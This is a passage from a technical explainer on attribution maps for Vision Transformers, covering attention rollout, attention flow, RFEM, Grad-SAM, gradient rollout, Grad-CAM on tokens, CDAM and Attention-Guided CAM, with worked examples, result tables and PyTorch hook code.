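Carrying a single row through the layers avoids multiplying full matrices. Multiplying from layer 1 upwards gives the wrong result, but its entries also sum to 1, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the mistake. The halving doesn't affect the heat map, because without it every entry of $R$ is $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times as large, and min-max scaling removes that factor.

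Each entry of $R$ is a sum over paths. A path from the final class token to an input patch passes through one token at each level in between, and its value is the product of the weights along it. With 197 tokens and twelve layers, there are $197^{11}$ (about $10^{25}$) paths to each patch, and the matrix product adds them up without listing them.

A model with two layers, a class token and two patches is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the first layer's matrix, after adding the identity and halving, is

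$$\tilde A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1\\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the class token's row in the second layer is $(0.6,\ 0.1,\ 0.3)$. Rollout multiplies that row by the matrix:

- class token: $0.6\times0.6 + 0.1\times0.05 + 0.3\times0.05 = 0.38$
- patch 1: $0.6\times0.3 + 0.1\times0.9 + 0.3\times0.05 = 0.285$
- patch 2: $0.6\times0.1 + 0.1\times0.05 + 0.3\times0.9 = 0.335$

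Before the halving, the second layer's weights were 0.2 on the class token, 0.2 on patch 1 and 0.6 on patch 2. A last-layer map would therefore make patch 2 three times as bright as patch 1, while the rollout map makes them nearly equal. Most of the difference comes from the path with weight $0.6\times0.3 = 0.18$. The class token collected a good deal from patch 1 in the first layer and kept it through the residual connection.

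The usual reason for preferring rollout is that a single layer's attention can misrepresent what reaches the class token over the whole network. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which fine-tunes a Vision Transformer towards human attention patterns, uses rollout for this reason.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation with those changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller on a larger pretrained sentiment classifier, where they used input gradients for the comparison instead. The correlations there were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

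### Attention flow

In the same paper, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from the final class token to a given input. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe share its capacity. In the two-layer example, the flow to patch 1 is $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45$, and the flow to patch 2 is $0.1 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.45$.

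| Method | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's raw weights | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attention rollout | 0.285 | 0.335 |
| Attention flow | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The same attention weights can therefore favour patch 2 clearly, narrowly or not at all. Flow did about as well as rollout in the verb test, with a correlation of 0.70 at the last layer. However, the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the second power for rollout. For that reason, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) leaves flow out of its comparison of several methods on images.

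### Which layers to include

Rollout treats early layers the same as late ones, so it includes their noise. Im and colleagues tried leaving out some of the early layers. In their system, DeiT-Tiny picks the most relevant patches of an image, and a much larger model on a server classifies the image from those patches alone. Rollout over all layers marked the main object well, but accuracy was lower than with last-layer attention unless the system kept only a small fraction of the patches. Rollout over layers 7 to 12 did better than either.

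That is good evidence about which patches are useful, but the model that used them was different from the one that produced the map. The best range of layers also varies between models. DeiT-Small, which also has twelve layers, did best from layer 5. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found the same noise in early layers with DecompX, a method that tracks contributions through more of each layer than its attention weights. They got their best overall results by adding up maps starting in the second half of the network.

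Skipping layers has a drawback in principle, because it restores the assumption that rollout was meant to remove. A rollout that starts at layer 7 treats each patch token entering that layer as if it still described only its own patch. The last-layer map is the extreme case, a rollout that starts and ends at layer 12.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout would exactly describe a network built only from averaged attention and residual connections. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes it as a simplification of the model. (GAE weights the attention matrices by positive gradients before rolling them out.) *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) says the simplification omits value and output projections, normalisation layers and MLPs. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) adds skip connections to the list, but this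 is a mistake because rollout represents them with the identity matrix.

Rollout doesn't use the value vectors, so it can't measure how much a patch contributes per unit of weight. It also can't show whether a patch raises or lowers a class score, because attention weights are never negative and neither are their products. Suppose that in the second layer of the example, each unit of weight on patch 1 raises the cat score by 1, and each unit on patch 2 lowers it by 1. Patch 1 then adds 0.2 to the score through that layer and patch 2 subtracts 0.6, but patch 2 is still brighter in the rollout map. Rollout doesn't use the classifier's weights either, so the map is the same for every class.

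*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) accepts that rollout is not class-specific, but argues that it stays closer to the model's forward computation than methods that use gradients afterward, because the attention matrices are part of that computation. This is true of the routing between tokens, but the prediction also depends on the information the tokens carry and on what the MLPs do with it.

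*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) uses the Dobrushin coefficient to measure how much the rows of a rollout matrix differ. For a matrix whose rows sum to 1, the coefficient compares the two most different rows, ranging from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no overlap. For the 24-layer DINOv2-L, rollout averaged over 512 images had a coefficient of 0.0022, so any two rows shared at least 99.78% of their weight. The average map would therefore be almost the same whether it started from the class token or from a corner patch. If attention mixed the tokens this way, they would all end up nearly alike, but DINOv2-L's patch tokens are distinct enough for outlining objects and estimating depth pixel by pixel. Rola concludes that whatever keeps the tokens distinct must lie in the parts that rollout omits or in the weight it gives to the residual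 path.

### The equal split between attention and residual

The factor of one half in rollout comes from the simplified layer, where attention adds $\bar A_\ell Z_{\ell-1}$, a mixture of the tokens themselves. Nishankar and colleagues describe the result as an equal mixture of the two paths. A real layer mixes value vectors, transforms the mixture with another learned matrix, and adds the result to the token. This update need not be as large as the token.

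In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) studied text models. They separated each token's output into the part from other tokens and the part from the token itself, and compared the lengths of the two vectors. Other tokens accounted for 18.8% on average in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base, where rollout's formula implies 48.6% and 47.9%. The share in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so no other single constant would fit either.

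Image models also vary. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that the class token stays mostly unchanged in the first few layers and then changes rapidly, mainly through the MLPs, while patch tokens change mostly in the early layers. Rola points out that DINOv2 multiplies each channel of every update by a learned factor.

The choice can change which patch looks more important. The next table repeats the two-layer example with the same raw attention weights but varies the share given to attention, with the rest going to the residual path.

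| Attention's share in layer 1 | Attention's share in layer 2 | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.285 | 0.335 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.174 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.294 | 0.194 |

In the last row, patch 1 overtakes patch 2. Measuring the shares would settle the question for a given model and image, but that requires the value vectors, so the map would no longer come from attention weights alone.

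### Filtering the heads statistically

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, keep rollout but change how it handles heads. Their method, RFEM, rolls out each head separately instead of averaging first. For head $h$ it multiplies the matrices $A_h^{(\ell)} + I$ over all layers to get $\hat A_h$, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the entries. It then builds a matrix $B_h$ that has a 1 wherever an entry lies at least $K$ standard deviations above the mean, and a 0 everywhere else. The last step adds up these matrices, each weighted by its head's largest entry:

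$$M = \sum_{h} \max(\hat A_h)\, B_h$$

The class token's row of $M$ is the heat map. The threshold adapts to each head, so a head with a few strong peaks keeps them, and flat heads no longer dilute them. Ayyar and colleagues tried values of $K$ from −0.5 to 2 and found that 0.5 to 1 generally worked best, since lower values let noise through and higher values removed useful patches.

Rolling out heads separately can make the RFEM map depend on how the heads are numbered, which is arbitrary, and the filter doesn't fix this. The method multiplies head 3 of layer 1 by head 3 of layer 2, and so on. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with their learned weights, can therefore change the map even though the model's predictions stay the same. Ordinary rollout avoids this because it averages the heads in each layer. Abnar and Zuidema had already warned that treating heads separately wrongly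 assumes that they don't exchange information between layers.

The class-specific variant, RFEM-Class, multiplies every attention weight by its gradient for the chosen class before adding the identity matrix. The remaining steps are the same.

Ayyar and colleagues compared the maps from ViT-B/16 models with human attention on two datasets. MexCulture has eye-tracking data from people identifying the architectural style of Mexican buildings in 284 photographs. SALICON records where people pointed with a mouse to show what they were looking at in everyday scenes, and the comparison used 1,000 of its images. The table also includes deletion scores, where lower is better, and AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance backwards from the class score through every layer.

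| Map | Correlation with gaze, MexCulture | Correlation with pointing, SALICON | Deletion, MexCulture | Deletion, SALICON | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.011 |
| RFEM | 0.450 | 0.603 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.012 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.489 | 0.676 | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.030 |
| AttnLRP | 0.417 | 0.673 | 0.315 | 0.312 | 0.090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.630 | 0.414 | 0.324 | 0.032 |

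Filtering brought rollout closer to human attention on both datasets and took almost no extra time. The gain on MexCulture, 0.04, is small compared with the variation between images (standard deviation about 0.17). Ayyar and colleagues also used MexCulture to study the effect of $K$.

On SALICON, filtering raised the correlation with human pointing from 0.550 to 0.603 but left the deletion score almost unchanged (0.324 before, 0.323 after). The filtered maps looked more like human attention but were not measurably better at finding the patches that the model relied on. On 5,000 ImageNet images, measured by the area between the two removal orders, RFEM scored 8.05 and RFEM-Class 8.33, compared with 8.69 for AttnLRP and 0.02 for a random map.

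Ayyar and colleagues argue that agreement with human gaze should matter more than other criteria, because people read the maps. That makes sense if the aim is a map that people find easy to follow. It is the wrong priority for finding out what a model relies on, because gaze data, like human-drawn boxes, can only show whether a map is plausible.

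## Adding class gradients and adapting Grad-CAM to tokens

Attention weights are the same for every class, so a class-specific map needs another input, usually the gradient of the class score. Some methods multiply this gradient by the attention weights, while others apply the Grad-CAM formula to the tokens. Researchers have called both "Grad-CAM on a ViT", although their maps can look quite different.

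### Weight times gradient

Let $G_{ij} = \partial s_c/\partial A_{ij}$ be the gradient of the score for class $c$ with respect to one attention weight in one head. It measures how fast the score changes as token $i$ puts more weight on token $j$ while the head's other weights stay the same. By the chain-rule result from the section on hooks, $G_{ij} = g_i \cdot V_j$, where $g_i = \partial s_c/\partial O_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output at token $i$.

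A gradient is only a rate, so a patch can have a large gradient and still contribute almost nothing because its weight is tiny. Multiplying by the weight corrects this:

$$A_{ij}G_{ij} = g_i \cdot (A_{ij}V_j)$$

The vector in brackets is what token $i$ receives from token $j$ in this head, so the product depends on the value vectors, which a map of the raw weights leaves out. The product also estimates the effect of removing the connection. A small change $\Delta A$ changes the score by about $\sum_{ij} G_{ij}\,\Delta A_{ij}$. Setting one weight to zero changes that weight by $-A_{ij}$, so the estimated drop in the score is $A_{ij}G_{ij}$.

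In the two-layer example from the previous section, the products for "cat" were 0.2 for patch 1 and −0.6 for patch 2. If the gradients for "dog" were −0.5 and 2, the same weights (0.2 and 0.6) would give products of −0.1 and 1.2, so the two maps would be nearly opposite.

This local estimate is accurate only while the score changes roughly linearly. Suppose a photograph shows both of a dog's ears and either one is enough for a high "dog" score. A small change at either ear may barely affect the score, so both products are close to zero, even though hiding both ears would lower the score sharply.

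The gradient also treats each weight as free to change alone, but softmax forces every row to sum to 1. The gradient with respect to the attention logits takes this into account:

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial S_{ij}} = A_{ij}\Big(G_{ij} - \sum_m A_{im}G_{im}\Big)$$

The subtracted sum is the row's attention-weighted average gradient. If every token in the row had a gradient of 2, moving attention between them would not change the score, and all the logit gradients would be zero. The products $A_{ij}G_{ij}$ would still give the raw attention map multiplied by 2.

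*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses the attention gradient itself as the signal and combines it across layers. The methods below and Attention-Guided CAM keep the multiplication.

### Grad-SAM

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, average the positive products over the whole network. They designed the method for the text model BERT, but it works for any model with self-attention. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads and $N$ tokens, the score of token $j$ is

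$$r_j = \frac{1}{LHN}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i} A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}\big(G^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\big).$$

A token scores highly if other tokens attend to it and if more attention to it would raise the class score. The sum runs down column $j$, which holds the attention that token $j$ receives. Barkan and colleagues describe this as a sum over a row, but their definition of the attention matrix puts the queries on the rows, so a row holds the attention that a token gives. This difference matters in an implementation because, in the last layer of a Vision Transformer with a class token, row sums would be zero for every patch.

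The ReLU has to come before the sum. Barkan and colleagues found that BERT has many attention weights close to zero with negative gradients, whose products can together cancel the few large positive ones. To test this, they kept only the top-ranked words of each text (20% for the AG News articles, 30% for the IMDB film reviews), masked the rest, and measured how well BERT still classified the text. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

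| Ranking of words by | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Gradient | 0.792 | 0.715 |
| Positive part of gradient | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| Weight × positive part of gradient (Grad-SAM) | 0.921 | 0.949 |
| No masking | 0.942 | 0.957 |

Most of the improvement comes from the ReLU, and then multiplying by the weights adds only 0.010 on AG News and 0.003 on IMDB. Barkan and colleagues also masked the top 20% of words and measured the drop in accuracy. Grad-SAM caused the largest drop on three of the four datasets, but on AG News the class token's plain attention caused a larger drop (0.177 against 0.140).

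Grad-SAM adds up scores from each layer without tracking how information moves between layers. If patch 50 attends to patch 100 in layer 9, the product of the attention and its gradient counts towards the location of patch 100, although by then that token contains information from much of the image.

### Gradient attention rollout

Gradient attention rollout puts the products into the rollout formula so that they follow paths through the layers. It comes from a code repository by Jacob Gildenblat, *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, rather than from a paper. The reason given there is that ordinary rollout shows where the network attended but not whether it used those locations for the final classification. For each layer, the method averages the products over the heads and then sets negative results to zero:

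$$E_\ell = \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} A^{(\ell,h)} \odot G^{(\ell,h)}\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. By default the code also sets the smallest 90% of the entries to zero. It then adds the identity matrix, rescales the rows to sum to 1, multiplies the layers' matrices together and takes the class token's row as the map.

Grad-SAM applies the ReLU before combining heads, and gradient attention rollout applies it afterwards. Suppose two heads give patch A products of 0.30 and −0.20, and give patch B 0.08 and 0.04. Averaging first makes B brighter, with 0.06 against 0.05 for A. Applying the ReLU first makes A brighter, with 0.15 against 0.06 for B. This is because averaging first lets one head's evidence against the class offset another's evidence for it, while applying the ReLU first discards the evidence against it.

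The identity matrix causes a less obvious difference from ordinary rollout. There, the rows of the attention matrix sum to 1, so attention and the residual path have equal shares. The row sums of $E_\ell$ depend on the size of the gradients. Leaving out the rescaling of the rows, the product of the layers is

$$(I+E_{12})\cdots(I+E_1) = I + \sum_\ell E_\ell + \sum_{\ell>m} E_\ell E_m + \dots$$

If each row of $E_\ell$ sums to 0.01, the single-layer terms add up to 0.12 per row and the 66 two-layer terms to 0.0066. The map is then almost equal to the sum of the class token's rows over all layers, and the longer paths that rollout was designed to follow contribute little. Multiplying all class scores by 100 would leave their order unchanged but make the longer paths dominate. The map can therefore depend on the scale of the score, or on whether the user takes the gradient of the score or of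 the probability.

Two public implementations do not follow the formula. One is reproduced in the PyTorch forum post *Suggestions of memory efficiency*, and the other is in Orobix's *vit_explainability*, part of the software library quadra. Both match weights and gradients by list position, although the backward hooks store the gradients in reverse order, as described in the section on hooks. In a 12-layer model, this means no layer is matched with its own gradients. Reversing one of the lists fixes this.

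Both versions also rescale the matrix incorrectly, dividing column $j$ by the sum of row $j$ when they should divide each row by its own sum (`a / a.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)`). This matters little when the entries of $E_\ell$ are small, because all row sums are then almost equal. Orobix's version uses only layers 7, 8, 11 and 12 by default to save GPU memory, although its documentation says that using all layers gives the best maps. A study that runs either version unchanged does not test the published idea.

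Later variants change how the method combines heads or layers. *GMAR* (2025) uses class gradients to weight the heads, which ordinary rollout treats as equally important. FocusViT, by Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), combines gradient-weighted attention from different layers according to a measure of faithfulness. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* multiplies the gradients by relevance scores passed back from the output, instead of by attention weights.

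### Why the final patch tokens get no gradient

On a convolutional network, Grad-CAM usually uses the last feature map before the classifier. In a Vision Transformer, the closest equivalent is the final patch tokens, with their 768 entries serving as channels. But in a model with a class token, the classifier uses only token 0, so the gradient for every final patch token is exactly zero, and averaging the patch gradients gives a blank map. Cheng (2025) points out that these tokens are also left untrained in the last layer. They would therefore be a doubtful basis for an explanation even with a nonzero gradient.

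Tracing the score back through layer 12 shows where the patches can still influence it. The table covers the six tensors in Wall and colleagues' taxonomy.

| Tensor in layer 12 | Shape | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised tokens before attention | 197 × 768 | reaches patches through their keys and values |
| Attention weights | 197 × 197 per head | only in the class token's row |
| Head outputs | 197 × 64 per head | only for the class token |
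| Normalised tokens before the MLP | 197 × 768 | only for the class token |
| MLP output | 197 × 768 | only for the class token |
| Residual stream after the layer | 197 × 768 | only for the class token |

The last moment at which patch tokens can affect the score is when the class token attends to them in layer 12. The normalised tokens that enter this attention step are therefore the latest token tensor with useful patch gradients. This is why the documentation of pytorch-grad-cam, a widely used library, recommends `model.blocks[-1].norm1` as the target layer for a ViT in its *Introduction*. In the notation of Grad-CAM, with $X$ for these tokens, the recipe is

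$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial X_{ik}}, \qquad M_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{768}\alpha_k X_{ik}\Big).$$

One forward hook is enough to compute it, and fused attention can stay on:

```python
store = {}
h = model.blocks[-1].norm1.register_forward_hook(
    lambda m, args, out: store.update(x=out))
scores = model(image)
g = torch.autograd.grad(scores[0, 282], store["x"])[0][0, 1:]
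x = store["x"][0, 1:].detach()            # 196 patch tokens x 768
gradcam = (x @ g.mean(0)).relu().reshape(14, 14)
h.remove()
```

*XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* advises choosing a target layer that outputs a plain tensor, because some modules return other objects.

The recipe avoids the zero gradients, but it gives all patches the same averaged weights $\alpha_k$. A patch is therefore bright if its vector points in the same direction as $\alpha$, and its own gradient hardly matters. Even a patch that receives no attention from the class token in layer 12 can be bright because it resembles patches that do.

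*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* instead uses the class token's row in the last attention layer as the feature map for its Grad-CAM baseline. It describes this as the best way its researchers found, without deriving it from the original method. Models that average their final patch tokens do not need this workaround. If the model normalises the tokens, averages them and applies a linear classifier, every patch gets the same gradient, $w_c/196$, and Grad-CAM on the normalised tokens gives the original class activation map apart from the ReLU and a constant factor.

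### CDAM

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, use the same tensor but keep each patch's own gradient. Their method, CDAM, gives patch $j$ the score

$$C_j = \sum_k X_{jk}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial X_{jk}} .$$

In the code above, this is `(x * g).sum(-1)`. CDAM has no ReLU, so its scores can be positive (evidence for the class) or negative (evidence against it). The same formula appears in pytorch-grad-cam as HiResCAM, a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations and gradients entry by entry.

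The score estimates what happens when the token's normalised vector grows slightly. Its value vector then grows, and so does its key, which changes how much attention the token attracts. Leaving out the bias terms in the keys and values, the two effects add up to

$$C_j = \sum_{h} A_{0j}\Big[G_{0j} + S_{0j}\big(G_{0j}-\bar G\big)\Big], \qquad \bar G = \sum_m A_{0m}G_{0m},$$

where each head has its own $A$, $G$ and $S$. The first term in the brackets gives weight times gradient for the class token's row. The second gives the effect of shifting attention towards or away from the patch. Both terms are multiplied by $A_{0j}$, which explains an observation by Brocki and colleagues that CDAM gives no score to patches without attention.

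They also report that CDAM works far better with normalised tokens than with raw ones. This is because layer normalisation cancels any change in a token's scale. In layer 12, a raw patch token affects the class score only through its normalised version, so multiplying the raw token by 1.01 doesn't change the score. The sum of the token's entries times their gradients is therefore zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero. For the same reason, applying HiResCAM to the output of layer 11 instead of `blocks[-1].norm1` gives a map of rounding noise.

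Brocki and colleagues tested CDAM on a small Vision Transformer trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels. They added a linear classifier that reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet. For 1,000 photographs with several labelled objects, they blurred pixels in both removal orders and measured the area between the curves of the class score. They then repeated the test with maps for another object in the same photograph. If the maps are class-specific, those for the wrong object should do much worse. The last column shows how far the area fell.

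| Map | Score with the right class | Fall with the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 393 | 0 |
| GAE | 643 | 293 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | 681 |
| CDAM | 632 | 739 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | 708 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 823 |

With the right class, CDAM did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but it was better at distinguishing classes. With the wrong class, its score fell below zero, so the map ranked the pixels partly in reverse, as one would expect if evidence for one animal is evidence against the other. GAE matched Grad-CAM with the right class but kept more than half its score with the wrong one, so much of what it marked was not specific to the class.

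The two variants depend less on a single local gradient. Smooth CDAM averages 50 maps, each computed with random noise added to the tokens, and Integrated CDAM averages gradients at 50 steps between zero and the actual tokens. Smooth CDAM scored highest in both columns.

Brocki and colleagues also measure a map's compactness as the share of pixels that score at most 5% of the maximum. CDAM reached 88% and Grad-CAM 54%. Every negative score counts towards compactness, which favours signed maps.

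CDAM can explain similarity to a set of examples instead of a class score. The user averages the class token's final vector over, say, 30 zebra images, then takes the gradient of the dot product between that average and a new image's vector. For one elephant photograph, the zebra map highlighted part of the wrinkled trunk, which Brocki and colleagues interpret as the model mistaking wrinkles for stripes. A removal test on the trunk could check this interpretation, which so far rests only on the map.

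Brocki and colleagues also trained a model to distinguish benign from malignant lung nodules in CT scans, and it reached a test accuracy of 85%. Its attention maps almost always marked the nodule, whichever class the model predicted. CDAM divided the same area into parts that raised the malignancy score and parts that lowered it. The CDAM map is more informative, but as they acknowledge, it covers only the last layer and the classifier. The first eleven layers have already mixed information between patches, so a positive score for a token does not prove that the evidence came from that token's location.

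### The choices that "Grad-CAM on a ViT" leaves open

Wall and colleagues' taxonomy separates choices that papers often leave unstated. One is the choice of tensor, which determines what the map describes. The 768 entries of each token can serve as channels, while a method that uses attention weights can treat the heads as channels or multiply each weight by its own gradient, as Grad-SAM does. Head outputs are less closely tied to a location because they have already mixed the values of many patches.

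Tokens in later layers have undergone more mixing. Wall and colleagues write that the normalised tokens before attention contain no information about relations between patches, but this is true only in layer 1, because the tokens entering attention in layer 12 have already been through eleven rounds of it.

The weights $\alpha_k$ can come from the average gradient over the patches or from the class token's gradient alone. At the end of layer 12, the average over patches is zero because the patch tokens can no longer affect the prediction. The class token's gradient still produces a map there by comparing each patch token with the direction in which moving the class token would raise the score. This map may outline the object well, but it describes tokens that have no effect on the prediction.

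For tensors with separate heads, the ReLU can come before or after the sum over heads, and the order can change which patch is brightest. According to the pytorch-grad-cam documentation, the library's `aug_smooth` option centres the map better around the objects by averaging maps over flipped and brightened or darkened copies of the image, and `eigen_smooth` removes noise by keeping only the main pattern in the weighted activations. Both options make a map more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

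Twelve layers, six tensors and two sources of weights already give 144 combinations for ViT-B/16. Wall and colleagues put the number of plausible mappings at well over 100, including raw attention. They drew many of these maps for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the model classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often produced more convincing maps than the last layer. A researcher who tries several settings and publishes the map that highlights the dog is selecting for plausibility, perhaps unintentionally.

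Comparisons between methods have the same weakness. Brocki and colleagues say their Grad-CAM baseline uses the outputs of the final attention layer. Taken literally, with gradients averaged over patches, that would give a blank map, so the baseline's score of 643 must come from some other tensor or weighting. Unclear baselines make conflicting results harder to interpret. For example, *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) reports a clear lead for Grad-CAM over gradient attention rollout, while *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports a near tie.

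### How papers report the method

In August 2026, Wall and colleagues published an audit of how researchers describe Grad-CAM on Vision Transformers. They screened about 550 papers by hand, kept the 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a Vision Transformer, and sorted those papers by the sources they cited for the method.

| Source given for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
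| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification, or a ViT-specific method that the paper says it uses | 26 | 15% |
| A ViT-specific method, without saying whether the paper uses it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
| None | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 set out a distinct method and 13 adopted one of those methods. Six of the 13 methods use token features and seven use attention weights. Among the 13 adopting papers, eight used the method from ALBEF, a model that links images and text, and three used the Grad-CAM version in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*.

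Citing the library is more informative than citing the original Grad-CAM paper because the code specifies the formula. The user still has to choose the layer, and the library averages the maps if given several layers.

Most of the papers (135) used the maps only as illustrations. Another 23 used them inside a larger system, for example to choose which patches to mask, and 17 used them for quantitative analysis. In these last 40 papers, an undocumented choice can change the results as well as a figure.

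The counts come from a limited sample. Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers from 2021 onwards. They kept only those available from the Computer Vision Foundation's open archive, the NeurIPS conference proceedings or the journal *IEEE Access*, which excludes most medical journals, and added some papers through citations. Their broad definitions included relatives of Grad-CAM that use no gradients and models that combine convolution with attention. When a paper described its method incompletely, they had to infer the missing details, which some authors may have documented fully in their code.

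The audit also did not test whether any of the maps were faithful. A map may be faithful or misleading whether the paper fully specifies its method or cites only the original Grad-CAM. The figures support only the conclusion that readers of most of these papers cannot tell from the cited sources which calculation produced the map. To make a map reproducible, Wall and colleagues ask authors to state the tensor, the layer, the score they differentiated, how they treated the class token and heads, and how they mapped the result back to the image.

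## How Attention-Guided CAM works and how it scored

Attention-Guided CAM (AG-CAM) also multiplies attention by its class gradient, but it first replaces the attention weights with a sigmoid of the attention logits, which shrinks the differences between patches. Leem and Seo (2024) designed the method in *Attention Guided CAM* mainly to produce a map that covers the whole object, so that a classifier trained only on class labels can also locate objects.

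Leem and Seo started from a defect in two older kinds of map, attention rollout and the relevance maps of *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. On photographs with a uniform background, these maps often had a very bright spot far from the object. Leem and Seo attribute the spots to softmax, which exaggerates the largest logits in a row, and suggest that background patches get high logits because their pixels are similar. High-norm tokens, covered in a later section, are another possible cause. In either case, the model used the attention weights at these spots, so smoothing them changes only the map.

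### The algorithm step by step

Let $S$ be the attention logits, $A$ the attention weights and $G$ the gradient of the class score with respect to $A$. (The paper uses $A$ for the logits.) For ViT-B/16, the value of patch $j$ is

$$M^c_j = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} \sigma\big(S^{(\ell,h)}_{0j}\big)\,\text{ReLU}\big(G^{(\ell,h)}_{0j}\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Only the class token's row of each matrix appears. In timm, the calculation takes seven steps:

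1. Hook `q_norm` and `k_norm` in every layer to save the queries and keys. No module outputs the logits, but the class token's query, multiplied by the scale factor and all the keys, gives its 197 logits in each head.
2. Turn off fused attention and hook `attn_drop` in every layer to save the attention weights, still linked to the class score.
3. Run the model on the image, backpropagate one class score to the saved weights, and keep the class token's row of each gradient.
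4. Set the negative gradients to zero.
5. Apply the sigmoid to the logits and multiply the result by the gradients, entry by entry.
6. Add up the products over all heads and layers, which leaves 197 numbers.
7. Drop the class token's own entry, reshape the other 196 into a 14 by 14 grid, and enlarge it to the size of the image.

```python
import torch, timm

timm.layers.set_fused_attn(False)              # before building the model
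model = timm.create_model("vit_base_patch16_224", pretrained=True).eval()
q, k, A, handles = {}, {}, {}, []

def keep(store, i):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        store[i] = output                      # returns None, changes nothing
    return hook

for i, b in enumerate(model.blocks):
    handles += [b.attn.q_norm.register_forward_hook(keep(q, i)),
                b.attn.k_norm.register_forward_hook(keep(k, i)),
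                b.attn.attn_drop.register_forward_hook(keep(A, i))]

scores = model(image)
G = torch.autograd.grad(scores[0, 282], [A[i] for i in range(12)])

heat = torch.zeros(197)
for i, b in enumerate(model.blocks):
    S = (q[i][:, :, :1] * b.attn.scale) @ k[i].transpose(-2, -1)
    heat += (S.sigmoid() * G[i][:, :, :1].relu()).sum(dim=(0, 1, 2)).detach()
heat = heat[1:].reshape(14, 14)
for h in handles:
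    h.remove()
```

The code saves the attention weights only because it has to take the gradient at that point in the model, and it never includes them in the product.

AG-CAM closely resembles Grad-SAM. The main differences are that Grad-SAM multiplies by the attention weights and counts the attention a patch receives from every token, not just from the class token.

### Which paths the gradient follows

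Attention in layer 5 can affect the class score by many routes. Leem and Seo follow only the class token's own path through the later layers. Write $z'_\ell$ for the class token after the attention step of layer $\ell$, and $z_\ell$ for the class token after that layer's MLP. Their gradient is

$$\beta_{12} = \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial z'_{12}},\qquad \beta_\ell = \beta_{\ell+1}\,\frac{\partial z_\ell}{\partial z'_\ell},\qquad G^{(\ell,h)}_{0j} = \beta_\ell\cdot\frac{\partial z'_\ell}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}_{0j}} .$$

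The recursion goes through every MLP, but it treats the step from $z_\ell$ to $z'_{\ell+1}$ as a plain copy. The residual connection does copy $z_\ell$, but the attention module in layer $\ell+1$ also takes it as input. A change in the class token therefore changes its next query and which patches it attends to. Patch tokens can also attend to the changed class token and pass that information back to it in a later layer.

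An ordinary backward pass includes all these effects, so the code above does not compute the paper's gradient exactly. The two versions agree in layer 12 and can differ in the other eleven layers. To get the paper's version, block the gradient at the input of every attention module before running the model:

```python
cut = [b.attn.register_forward_pre_hook(
           lambda m, args: (args[0].detach(), *args[1:]))
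       for b in model.blocks]
```

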